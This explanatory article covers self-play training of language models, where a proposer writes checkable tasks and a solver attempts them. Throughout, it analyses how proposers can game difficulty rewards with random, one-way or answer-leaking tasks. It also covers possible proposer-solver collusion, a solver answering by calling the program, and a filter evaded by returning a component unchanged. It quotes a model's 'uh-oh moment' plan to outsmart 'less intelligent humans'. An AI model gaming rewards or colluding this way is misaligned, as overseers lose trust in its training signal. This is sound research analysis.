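# Self-Generated Training Problems in Self-Play: Unsolvable, Ill-Posed and Gamed Tasks

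## How a model is trained on problems it writes itself

Large language models get much of their skill in mathematics and programming from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. People usually supply these problems, but a growing number of research groups now let the model supply them as well. One role, the proposer, writes a task. Another, the solver, attempts it, and a checker, an ordinary program such as a Python interpreter, decides which attempts are right. Both roles learn from the outcome. Researchers call this self-play, after the backgammon and Go programs that learned by playing against themselves, or asymmetric self-play when they want to stress that the two roles do different jobs.

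Self-generated problems never run out, and they can get harder as the solver improves. But the proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver often fails, and the solver can fail because of flaws it can't learn anything useful from, such as a missing condition or a wrong answer key. Rewarding difficulty therefore encourages some of these flaws as much as it encourages good hard problems.

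### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In the older method for language models, the score came from a reward model, a separate neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for the last stage of training, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function returns a fixed positive score for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In school mathematics, it compares the final number with an answer key. In formal mathematics, it can be the compiler for the proof language Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows.

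Grouped methods compare several attempts at the same problem with each other. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls them the dominant paradigm for language models. A widely used one is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In the setup of *The Halt Vector* (2026), it samples eight attempts per problem, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, and pushes the model towards the attempts that scored above average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems stuck with every attempt wrong the "dead zone". The zone was large among the hard problems in that work, where plain GRPO solved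 only about 35% within sixteen tries.

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, a group of n tries contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight tries, this probability is above 99% at p = 0.5, and *DRIFT* (2026) gives a minimum of 83.2% for p from 0.2 to 0.8. It is about a third at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01. The solver therefore learns mostly from problems it sometimes gets right, so training needs a continuing supply of them.

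### The loop

A round of self-play has five steps. The notation follows *CompassPlay* (2026).

1. Propose. The proposer receives some seed material, such as a few past tasks or a theorem, and writes a new task.
2. Admit. A program tests whether the task is usable at all. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a recent system for long multi-step tasks, this admission check throws out malformed tasks and tasks whose completion nothing can verify, and the proposer earns zero for them.
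3. Attempt. The solver samples k answers, often eight, and the checker v marks each one 1 or 0. The average of the marks is the solve rate s.
4. Score. Each solver attempt keeps its own mark as its reward. The proposer receives a single number r, computed from s.
5. Update. Reinforcement learning adjusts both roles, and the next round starts with a slightly different solver.

Systems differ in how they set up and train the proposer and solver. Some use one network for both roles, with a different prompt for each. Bailey and colleagues start two networks from the same model and train them separately. *Explorer-Zero* alternates between training the proposer and training the solver. While the proposer learns, the solver stays frozen, and its eight attempts are used only to measure the solve rate. The solver then trains on fresh attempts.

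The usual difficulty reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses exactly this formula in a system that writes Python puzzles for itself to solve. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, one solved in four earns 0.5, and one solved in seven earns 0.125. If all eight attempts fail, the reward is zero, so a single success separates the highest reward from none. Other versions move the peak. Bailey and colleagues give no reward for the easiest 30% of each batch. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) starts from 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when half the attempts succeed. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) places the peak at roughly the same point for Self-play SWE-RL, a system that plants and repairs software bugs.

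Between the extremes, the solver's average score on a task is s and the proposer's is 1 − s. An easier task raises the solver's score and lowers the proposer's by the same amount, so a network that plays both roles cannot raise both scores on the same task. The solver's score is also a poor guide to its progress, because it is highest on tasks that every attempt solves, and in a grouped method those tasks produce no learning.

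### Seven ways for a task to be bad

The formula treats every failed attempt alike. Tasks, however, go wrong in quite different ways.

- Does not run. "`def f(x): return x + y`. What is `f(3)`?"
  Nothing defines `y`, so Python stops with an error.
- Ambiguous, or ill-posed. "Two trains leave a station at 60 and 80 km/h. How far apart are they after an hour?"
  The answer is 20 km if they head the same way and 140 km if they head in opposite directions.
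- Wrong answer key. "How many primes are there below 30? Key: 9."
  There are ten. Whoever made the key forgot 2.
- Unsolvable. "Find a whole number whose square ends in 7."
  No square does, so the checker will reject every attempt.
- Trivial. "`def f(x): return x`. What is `f(7)`?"
  Every attempt gets it right.
- Artificially difficult. "Start from 1 and carry out these ninety additions and subtractions in order."
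  There is no idea to find, and the solver fails only when it slips somewhere in the list.
- Sound but useless. "Spell *marble* backwards and drop the vowels."
  It is a fair question, except that the proposer has already set three hundred like it with other words.

A solve rate of zero can come from the program that does not run, the impossible square, or a sound problem somewhat beyond the solver, and the rate alone cannot distinguish them. The difficulty reward is zero for all three. This keeps the proposer from learning to write impossible tasks, but it also throws away good hard ones. If the solver gets a sound problem right one time in twenty, all eight attempts will fail about two thirds of the time. A solve rate of one identifies trivial tasks reliably enough, but it can also come from an ambiguous question on which all eight attempts happened to make the same assumption as the answer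 key.

Flawed problems do the most harm when some attempts match the answer key and others don't. Suppose the key to the two-trains problem is 20 km, and three of eight attempts reach it by assuming that the trains head the same way. The solve rate is 3/8 and the proposer's reward is 0.625, the same as for a sound problem of that difficulty. The wrong key to the primes problem does more harm. If the solver counts correctly seven times and forgets 2 once, only the wrong count matches the key. The proposer then receives 0.875, the highest possible reward, and the training step pushes the solver towards the wrong count.

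A task decided by pure chance can earn the proposer nearly as much. For a task with true success probability p and k attempts, the difficulty reward averages (1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a program prints a random whole number from 1 to 4, the output of one run is recorded as the answer key, and the solver guesses each number equally often. Each guess matches a quarter of the time, so with eight attempts the proposer earns 0.65 on average. To two decimals, that is the highest average any task can reach under this formula with eight attempts. Running the program twice before admitting the task would often reveal that its output is random. The same check would not catch ninety lines of arithmetic or the three-hundredth word-reversal task, because both are valid.

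According to *Skill Self-Play*, rewarding a proposer only for medium difficulty "frequently invites" it to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so the system rewards only tasks that pass a yes-or-no quality filter. Under the medium-difficulty reward alone, a strictly unsolvable task should get no reward, because its solve rate is zero. But the system's checker can return any score from 0 to 1, so a task that nobody can fully satisfy could still get a medium score through partial credit. Bailey and colleagues report a different drift over long training runs, towards valid but needlessly complicated problems.

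### Does a solution exist, and who supplies it?

A central question in much of this work is whether a correct solution exists by construction, meaning that the way the task was created guarantees one, and if so, who supplies it. Researchers faced this question in work on simulated mazes and robots, years before anyone tried self-play on language models.

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained one agent with two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes a task by acting for a while, then hands over to Bob, who must either repeat what Alice did from the same starting point or undo it. In the repeat version, Alice's own moves are a solution. The repeat version works only in environments that can be reset, and the undo version only in those where moves are reversible or nearly so.

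Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the number of steps Bob takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ·max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the number of steps Alice takes, so it increases with Bob's steps and decreases with Alice's own. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. In one maze experiment, an episode lasted at most 80 steps and γ was 0.1. If Bob failed a task that Alice had set in 10 steps, Alice received 6, but if the task had taken Alice 30 steps, Alice received only 2. Alice's best policy is therefore to set the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do.

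Alice's learning mattered. In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because Bob never saw a long journey. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in the reward, which encourages Alice to find the single hardest task but not to cover the range of hard tasks. In a swimming simulation, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction. The tasks were all solvable but lacked variety.

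When every task is guaranteed to have a solution, a designer can reward the task-setter whenever the solver fails. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) did this in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, using a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. Alice moves the objects, the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal, and Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and 0 if Bob succeeds. Alice earns the 5 points even for tasks that Bob never solves, because Alice's trajectory proves that the arrangement is reachable. When Bob fails, Bob also trains on that trajectory as a demonstration. The system still needed to check Alice's tasks. An episode ends if Alice has moved nothing or has knocked an object off the table, and Alice loses 3 points for a goal outside the permitted area.

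A problem can be guaranteed to have a solution that no solver will find. For example, the proposer can pick a random twenty-letter password, run it through a one-way scrambling function and ask the solver to recover the password from the output.

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) used measured success to choose goals, with no guarantee that each goal could be reached. A generator network learned to produce goals that the agent currently reached between 10% and 90% of the time. Success rates were estimated from at most four attempts per goal, so any lower threshold between 0 and 25% would have sorted the goals identically, but this was enough to steer training away from impossible goals. In one test, with a point moving in six dimensions, only about 0.02% of the space was reachable, and an agent trained on goals drawn evenly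 from the whole space spent nearly all its effort on goals it could not reach.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows what happens with neither safeguard. In one experiment, an adversary builds mazes for an agent to cross. When the adversary is rewarded simply for the agent's failure, it walls off the goal. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After 300 rounds, the researchers lifted the limit on the adversary's strength, and the robot's reward went to zero for the rest of training.

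The proposed remedy, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which tries the same maze. The adversary's reward is the regret, which is the antagonist's score minus the first agent's. A maze that nobody can cross gives both agents the same score and the adversary no reward, so the adversary does best with mazes that the antagonist crosses and the first agent does not. On a hand-made test maze named Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents trained against the failure-seeking adversary and none for agents trained on random layouts. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These results come from ten trials for each of five training runs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ordering.

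In practice, Dennis and colleagues computed regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average score. If a single solver plays both roles and each attempt scores 0 or 1, this formula becomes the difficulty reward used in the language-model systems. When at least one attempt succeeds, the best score is 1 and the average is the success rate s, so the reward is 1 − s. When no attempt succeeds, both scores are 0, and so is the reward. A single success by the solver may therefore be the only evidence that the task has a solution, and it is only as reliable as the checker that accepted it. If the answer key is wrong, that success is no evidence that the task can be solved.

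Language tasks can come with better evidence that they are solvable. If the proposer writes a program and an input, running the program in Python yields the correct output. A theorem statement has no such guarantee of a solution, however strict the proof checker. Bailey and colleagues took 5,000 theorem statements that software had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematics problems and used GPT-5 mini to flag those that a translation error appeared to have made impossible to prove. Removing the flagged statements left 3,323.

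## Absolute Zero: Python puzzles checked by running them

In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues released the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one network writes short Python programs and then answers questions about them. Running the programs gives the correct answers, so nobody has to write an answer key. The name refers to the absence of outside training problems. The network writes all of its own, apart from one seed program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues presented the work later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers have since used its reward as a baseline for their own.

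### One program, three puzzles

Each task starts from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. Hiding one of the three makes a puzzle.

| Task | Proposer writes | Python computes | Solver sees | Solver must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | a program and an input | the output | the program and the input | the output |
| Abduction | a program and an input | the output | the program and the output | an input that gives this output |
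| Induction | several inputs for an existing program, and a message | the output for each input | the message and half of the input-output pairs | a program that reproduces all the pairs |

Suppose a program returns x² + 1 and the input is 3, so the output is 10. The deduction task asks what the program returns for 3. The abduction task asks for an input that gives 10. The checker runs the program on the solver's answer and compares only the outputs, so it accepts both 3 and −3. For induction, the system picks a stored program and the proposer writes new inputs for it, ten in the printed example. The solver has to work out the program from five of the input-output pairs.

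Each of these tasks has a solution before the solver starts. In abduction it is the proposer's own input, and in induction it is the stored program. Similarly, Alice's own moves in asymmetric self-play prove that a goal is reachable. The answer key is correct even when the proposer has misread its own program. If the proposer writes a prime-counting program that leaves out 2, the correct answer for the primes below 30 is 9, because the task asks only what the program returns.

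Even with this guarantee, the proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver fails in all eight attempts, unlike in the robot-arm system of Plappert and colleagues. This makes sense, because a task can have an answer that the solver can't find.

### Penalties and the store of past tasks

Zhao and colleagues add penalties to the difficulty reward. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a malformed answer. The proposer also receives −1 for a task that fails an admission check, because the system counts such a task as badly formatted. There is no direct penalty for proposing a valid task that the solver has no chance of solving.

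A reward of zero can still act as a penalty. Before each update, the system subtracts from every reward the average for the same role and task type, then divides by the spread. If abduction proposals earn 0.3 on average, a hopeless one, which earns 0, becomes −0.3 before the division, and the update makes similar proposals less likely.

The same averaging removes a protection that the solver has under GRPO, where a problem has no effect on training if every attempt at it fails. Here the solver makes one training attempt per task, besides the eight that measure the solve rate, and the system compares that attempt with attempts at other tasks. An attempt at a task the solver cannot solve scores −0.5, which is usually below average, so the update pushes the solver away from whatever it tried, even if the approach was sensible.

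Each valid task goes into a buffer for its task type. The system shows the proposer six past tasks, drawn uniformly at random, and tells it to write something different. It also takes programs from the buffers for induction tasks, and fills a batch with old tasks when there are too few valid new ones.

A valid deduction or abduction task enters its buffer whether or not it earned any reward. An unsolved task is then as likely as a good one to be shown to the proposer as an example or given to the solver again as practice. Such tasks may be worth keeping, since a program that is hopeless for abduction may be fine for induction, and a task that is too hard now may be useful once the solver improves. But the system does not separate the two cases or remove tasks that stay hopeless. Zhao and colleagues also tried favouring recent tasks as examples, and mention "potential collapse" as the result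 without giving details.

### What the three checks let through

The first admission check runs the program on its input and requires it to finish without an error and return something. This rules out programs like the earlier one with an undefined `y`. The second check rejects programs that use any of fifteen banned modules and functions, including `random`, `time`, `subprocess` and `hashlib`. The third runs the program twice on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ.

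Zhao and colleagues define a valid program as one that, for every possible input, always gives the same output. To save computation, they check this by running the program twice on one input. Consider a program that returns one value 90% of the time and another value 10% of the time. It passes if the two runs agree, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With five runs it would still pass 59% of the time, and it would take 29 runs to bring the pass rate below 5%.

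The reward does not encourage unstable programs like this one. In abduction, the checker runs the program again on the solver's answer, so it would wrongly reject about one correct answer in ten. An easy task that should earn the proposer nothing would then earn about 0.1 on average. But the proposer also loses a point for each of the 18% of proposals that fail the check, so its average reward is 0.82 × 0.1 − 0.18, or roughly −0.1. Unstable programs can still get into the buffers by accident.

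Other kinds of unpredictable programs pass every time. Zhao and colleagues describe the two runs as independent, but the code in their paper makes both calls inside one Python process. Python's built-in `hash` function turns text into a number that, by default, stays the same within a process but changes when Python restarts. A program that returns `hash(s) % 4` therefore gives the same output twice and passes. The solver can't calculate the answer and has to guess among four values, so the proposer can earn the same 0.65 on average as for the random-number program described earlier. Making the second call in a new Python process would usually expose such a program.

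The proposer can get the same effect with ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a program puts its input through fifty rounds of multiplying, adding and taking remainders, then returns the remainder on division by 4. It gives the same output every time it runs on a given input, so repeated runs would never reject it. A solver that cannot carry out fifty rounds reliably has to guess, and the proposer again earns about 0.65. Some evidence suggests that the proposer did not drift this way. Zhao and colleagues found that answers to the proposed tasks became more varied during training, whereas a growing share of tasks with only a few possible outputs would have made them less varied.

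Abduction can also produce hopeless tasks, because some programs are easy to run but practically impossible to run backwards. The ban covers the best-known examples, the one-way scrambling functions in `hashlib` and `bcrypt`. But Zhao and colleagues present the list as protection for the Python environment, and it doesn't stop the proposer from writing one-way code by hand. For example, the proposer could write a program that multiplies two numbers and returns 0 if either is below 2, then choose two very long primes as the input. The check for numbers below 2 prevents the solver from answering with 1 and the product itself. The solver has to factor the product instead, which is hard enough for some encryption to rely on it. The program is deterministic, runs in an instant and uses no banned module.

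The proposer earns no reward for such a task, since all eight attempts will fail. But the task is valid, so it still goes into the buffer.

The checker for deduction answers may also be exploitable. The printed code loads the program and then evaluates the solver's answer as Python, so an answer that calls the program, such as `f(3)`, would match the key without the solver predicting the output. Zhao and colleagues do not report the solver doing this, and their full code may block it.

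### Hidden cases and the message in induction

Induction needs a different safeguard, because a solver could pass the visible cases with a program that looks up the five answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore test the program on all the pairs, including the half the solver has not seen. A lookup table fails on the hidden inputs if they differ from the visible ones. The prompt asks the proposer for varied inputs, but none of the three checks confirms that they vary.

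Infinitely many programs also fit any finite set of input-output pairs. The proposer's message is meant to narrow the choice, but the system doesn't constrain its content. The printed examples differ widely. In one, the program replaces each number in a list according to a small table (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, and so on) and adds up the results. The solver learns little more from the message than that the program takes a list and returns a number. The puzzle is still fair, because the five visible pairs determine the whole table if the solver assumes that the program adds up one fixed value per number.

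In the other example, the message gives the complete rule: sort the list, multiply each element by the number of places from its position to the end, and add the results. The solver only has to code it. Three of the five visible inputs are the numbers 1 to 4 in different orders, so they give the same output. The solver gets some sums wrong in its reasoning and at one point calls the correct outputs wrong, but its final program is correct, and the checker tests only the program.

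A misleading message would do more harm than either. Absolute Zero does not check the message against the program, so a proposer could describe the rule wrongly. If some attempts then follow the message and others follow the input-output pairs, the solve rate falls between 0 and 1, and the proposer earns a reward for the confusion. Induction is the only one of the three tasks whose questions must include a natural-language message, and Python cannot check that message.

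### Clutter, hints and leaked answers

One of the printed abduction tasks is much simpler than it looks. The proposer presents it as a puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, and the solver must recover the original list. The program runs to dozens of lines, with comments about zigzag and "hill-climbing" patterns and a final transformation that changes nothing. But the program uses only the list's length, never its values. A solver can work out from the printed output that the input had twenty items, and any list of twenty items gives the same output, so twenty zeros would be a correct answer. The task works only because the checker accepts any input that gives the right output. If the checker required the original list, a solver could find it only by luck.

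Zhao and colleagues measured this tendency with ComplexiPy, a tool that scores how hard code is for a person to follow. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 points higher on average than the programs the solver wrote to do the same job in induction. They conclude that the proposer often makes its code look more convoluted. The gap is small, and they encouraged it by prompting the proposer to write code that "requires long multi step reasoning". The proposed programs also became more complex during training, although the reward had no term for complexity.

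Zhao and colleagues tried adding standard measures of code complexity to the proposer's reward, and in other runs they rewarded programs that differed from the examples in the prompt or that had unusual answers. They list all of these among the approaches that were not particularly helpful, and report that the diversity rewards made no significant difference to performance. Adding the extra rewards to the main one gave more stable runs than three formulas that multiplied some of the terms.

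One variant of the system was meant to make tasks harder as the stock of programs grew. In half of the proposals, it required the new program f to use between one and three earlier programs as components, and a filter discarded any program that left one out. The proposer often passed the filter by returning the component's output unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x), which added no difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest running both programs and penalising the proposer when the outputs match, but they did not try this because the variant did not noticeably improve on the simpler system. The penalty would also miss a program that returned g(x) + 1.

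Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from the proposer's programs to make the tasks harder for the solver, and performance dropped significantly. Their explanation is that comments carry hints that make otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Under the difficulty reward, a hint that raises the solver's successes from none in eight attempts to one in eight increases the proposer's reward from 0 to its maximum of 0.875, and a more helpful hint brings a lower reward.

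Other programs contained global variables, values defined outside the main function, that could give away the answer. Removing them also lowered performance on the self-play tasks. One possible reason is that the proposer's reward then depended on a program different from the one it wrote. Zhao and colleagues also argue that a solver may learn from working out an answer it can already see. They left the variables in the final system, knowing that some training tasks would leak their answers. If the solver finds the leak on all eight attempts, the proposer gets no reward, but the task stays in the buffer. Both results could also be read as collusion, with the proposer and solver settling on tasks that the solver can answer from hints. The experiments can't confirm or rule this out because they measured only performance, not how many solutions relied on a hint or a leak.

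### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also reported several instances of concerning reasoning from a version of the system trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. At training step 132, the model's reasoning text included a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output would be very hard to deduce. The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They named this the "uh-oh moment", and argue that systems of this kind still need human oversight.

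Much of the passage restates the assignment. The prompt asks for a program whose output is hard to predict, describes the solver as a "test subject" and calls the task an I.Q. test, and the reward is highest when the solver nearly always fails. The passage is good evidence that this proposer could make puzzles convoluted for their own sake, which leads to artificial difficulty, but weak evidence that it is hostile towards people. Zhao and colleagues print one example, do not report how often such text appeared, and do not compare it with what the Llama model writes from the same prompt before self-play. The contempt for "less intelligent humans" could therefore come from the model's original training data, from self-play, or from chance.

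### Gains by model size

The main results, from 2025, use Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models from Alibaba that were far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Each score below is an average over three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, with the two subjects weighted equally.

| Starting model | Score before | Score after | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
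| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | +3.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | +3.6 | +22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.1 | +3.4 |

The Qwen models gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, with larger models gaining more. The 7B model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems from people. Llama gained less than the 4.5 points it gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems.

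Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the system trained only on Python puzzles. Part of the gain may reflect the model's low starting score. The 7B coder model scored 23.9 in mathematics before training and 39.1 after, while the standard instruction-tuned 7B model from the same family scored 37.0. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only thirty questions each, so one answer changes the score on either benchmark by 3.3 points.

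Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7B model, which scored 46.8 with the full system. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3, and leaving out only induction gave 43.8. Replacing the six past tasks in the proposer's prompt with a fixed prompt also gave 43.8, a loss of 3.0 points, compared with 1.4 from leaving the proposer untrained. Seeding the buffers with human-written problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, improved coding scores at first, but the advantage disappeared with further training and the mathematics scores ended lower. All of these runs kept the admission checks, so they do not measure how much the checks contribute.

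### A second look at the gains

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used the published code to examine what the 3B and 7B coder models had learned. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@128 is about 92%. A high score at small k therefore means that the model is reliable, while a high score at large k means only that it can find the answer within many tries.

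The self-play models beat their starting models on coding tasks and AIME problems at small k. At large k, the starting models did better, although the difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. Standard reinforcement learning has shown a similar pattern, with a more pronounced drop at large k.

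There is also a theoretical argument that self-play can only teach a model so much. This training samples answers from the model and then raises or lowers their probabilities. An answer with a probability of exactly zero is never sampled, so its probability stays at zero. If the starting model gives zero probability to every correct solution of a task, no amount of self-play will make it solve that task.

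The argument is valid, but it covers very little in practice, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. Chae and colleagues extend it to answers with very low probability by bounding how much their total probability can grow in one update. That total can still become large over a whole run. Growth of 5% per step over the 500 steps that Zhao and colleagues used would multiply a probability by tens of billions. The argument also treats each prompt separately, whereas training a network on one problem changes its answers to others. The pass@k curves are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they don't show whether a task that is hopeless when it enters the buffer ever becomes solvable.

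The proposer did learn to write harder questions, as its reward encouraged it to. Chae and colleagues collected 800 deduction questions from different points in the training run and had both the trained and the untrained 7B model answer each one eight times. Questions from later in training had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. Chae and colleagues did not test why they were harder. A question that needs a clever idea and a question with twice as many lines to trace would both have lower solve rates.

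Variety is also hard to judge from the published measures. Chae and colleagues found that the models' entropy fell during training, meaning their word choices became more predictable, although the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's. Zhao and colleagues reported that the proposed programs became more different from their reference examples. Both can be true, partly because a measure that counts the edits needed to turn one program into another can rise when programs get longer.

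Finally, Chae and colleagues changed the difficulty target by replacing the reward with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest for tasks of medium difficulty. *Skill Self-Play* also starts from this formula. Under it, a task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.25 instead of 0.875. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the entropy hardly changed. R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics, had used the same formula successfully, and Chae and colleagues infer that R-Zero's gains came from other parts of the system.

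*SPICE* (2025), a self-play system built around a collection of documents, provides contrary evidence. It compared several proposer rewards within one system, and the Absolute Zero reward led to scores 1.8 to 3.1 points lower than R-Zero's reward did on the three reported measures. According to *SPICE*, giving higher rewards for tasks that the solver fails more often "conflates difficulty with learning value".

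The source of the answer key might explain the disagreement. When Python supplies the key, one success in eight attempts is good evidence that the task is sound, so rewarding it highly does little harm. Without that guarantee, a low solve rate is more often a sign of a faulty question, and a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half gives such questions less credit. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The original reward is also not the best available for Python puzzles. *CompassPlay* reports beating it by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, with a reward based on how a task would change the solver instead of how often the solver fails.

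## What happens when the checks are removed

In May 2026, Pu and colleagues measured the effect of the admission check, which Zhao and colleagues had not tested. They built a loop like Absolute Zero around a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained it with and without the check. Without the check, the model could barely do the Python puzzles it had been trained on, whichever reward they used. They conclude that which tasks enter training matters more for stability than the reward does.

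### Four ways to score the same loop

The tasks are deduction puzzles like those in Absolute Zero, and the check again runs each program twice, with a ten-second limit. At each step the proposer writes 128 candidate tasks, and the solver attempts each one eight times to measure its solve rate. The solver then trains on eight tasks from the pool, with sixteen attempts at each. The pool starts with 32 seed tasks, and each training run lasts up to 700 steps.

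Pu and colleagues varied where each role's score comes from. A role is grounded if the Python interpreter decides its score. An ungrounded proposer relies on the model's own claims about the answer, and an ungrounded solver earns its reward by agreeing with its other attempts at the same task. They ran all four combinations with the check off, but only two with it on, one with both roles grounded and one with neither.

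They also repeated the experiment on a twin task, to rule out causes peculiar to Python. The proposer writes expressions in a tiny language with fifteen operators and two whole-number variables. For example, `ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), MUL(x, y))` means "if x is greater than y, return x − y, otherwise return x × y", so the inputs 5 and 2 give 3. An expression that returns a result always returns the same whole number for the same inputs. The model has no earlier experience of the language. The check evaluates each expression at 25 points, with x and y running from −2 to 2, and rejects it if any point gives no result. For instance, it rejects `DIV(x, y)` because y can be 0.

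| Proposer | Solver | Check | Accuracy on Python puzzles | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Before training | – | 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| grounded | grounded | on | 0.67 to 0.71 | about 0.60 |
| ungrounded | ungrounded | on | 0.67 to 0.71 | about 0.60 |
| grounded | grounded | off | under 0.01 | about 0.53 |
| ungrounded | grounded | off | under 0.01 | about 0.53 |
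| grounded | ungrounded | off | under 0.01 | below 0.53 |
| ungrounded | ungrounded | off | under 0.01 | 0.18 |

In Python, the untrained model got 14% of the puzzles right, so an accuracy under 1% means that training destroyed an ability the model already had. The results in the tiny language are less clear because the test has 150 questions, which gives an accuracy near 0.53 a margin of error of about eight points either way. The rise to 0.60 is within that margin, but the fall to 0.18 is far outside it.

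### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Pu and colleagues describe two routes to collapse, one of which starts with the solver's reward for agreement. Suppose a program returns 12, but the solver answers 10 in 50% of its attempts and 12 in 30%, and its other answers almost all differ from one another. If the reward for an attempt is the probability that another attempt gives the same answer, 10 earns 0.5, 12 earns 0.3, and the average over all attempts is about 0.34. Training favours attempts that score above average, so in the next round the solver is more likely to answer 10 and slightly less likely to give the correct answer.

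*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out where this process ends in a simplified model of training on a single problem. The model includes a term of adjustable strength that pulls all answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers and a strength below 0.1, the solver almost always commits to whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. Above about 0.28 it keeps its answers spread out, and in between, the outcome depends on the size of the initial lead. Because the term treats all answers alike, it never changes their order, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't put it ahead of a more common wrong one. In their experiments on real mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered the accuracy of a single try.

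Real training can go further than this model, because a network uses the same parameters for every problem and can learn to give the same answer to all of them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One question is about a sugar solution and another is about the top speed of a wheel. Qwen's working contains the correct result in both cases (68.4 grams, and the torque divided by the friction constant), yet its final answer to both is 0. All its attempts gave 0, so each one earned the full reward.

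Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can look reliable early in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, describes a case in which 92% of individual rewards were correct at the start of training, although only 37% of majority answers were. This happens because wrong attempts usually differ from each other. If three of sixteen attempts share a wrong answer, two are correct and eleven have different wrong answers, the vote rewards the three and rejects the rest, so it marks eleven attempts correctly. If training later brings fourteen attempts to the shared wrong answer and leaves two correct, the vote marks all sixteen incorrectly. In one run in the survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

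With the check off, a grounded proposer made an agreement-scored solver collapse faster, although Pu and colleagues had expected it to protect the solver. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that a proposer scored against the truth favours clean tasks with one definite output, and the solver settles on a shared answer fastest on those tasks. If ten answers to a muddled task are equally likely, any two attempts agree a tenth of the time, so no answer scores above average and training has no consistent direction. On a clean task the attempts tend to cluster, so training can strengthen a leading answer from the first step.

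This explanation is hard to reconcile with the other half of the results. The strict check also cleans the pool, so if clean tasks speed up false agreement, the check should have done so too. Yet with the check on, the solver that Pu and colleagues trained on agreement reached about the same accuracy as the grounded one. Running a grounded proposer and an agreement-scored solver with the check on would have tested this directly, but they ran that combination, and one other, only with the check off. In the tiny language, the run whose fall they quantify (to 0.18) had an ungrounded proposer, so the paradox may not hold there.

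### Programs without a single answer

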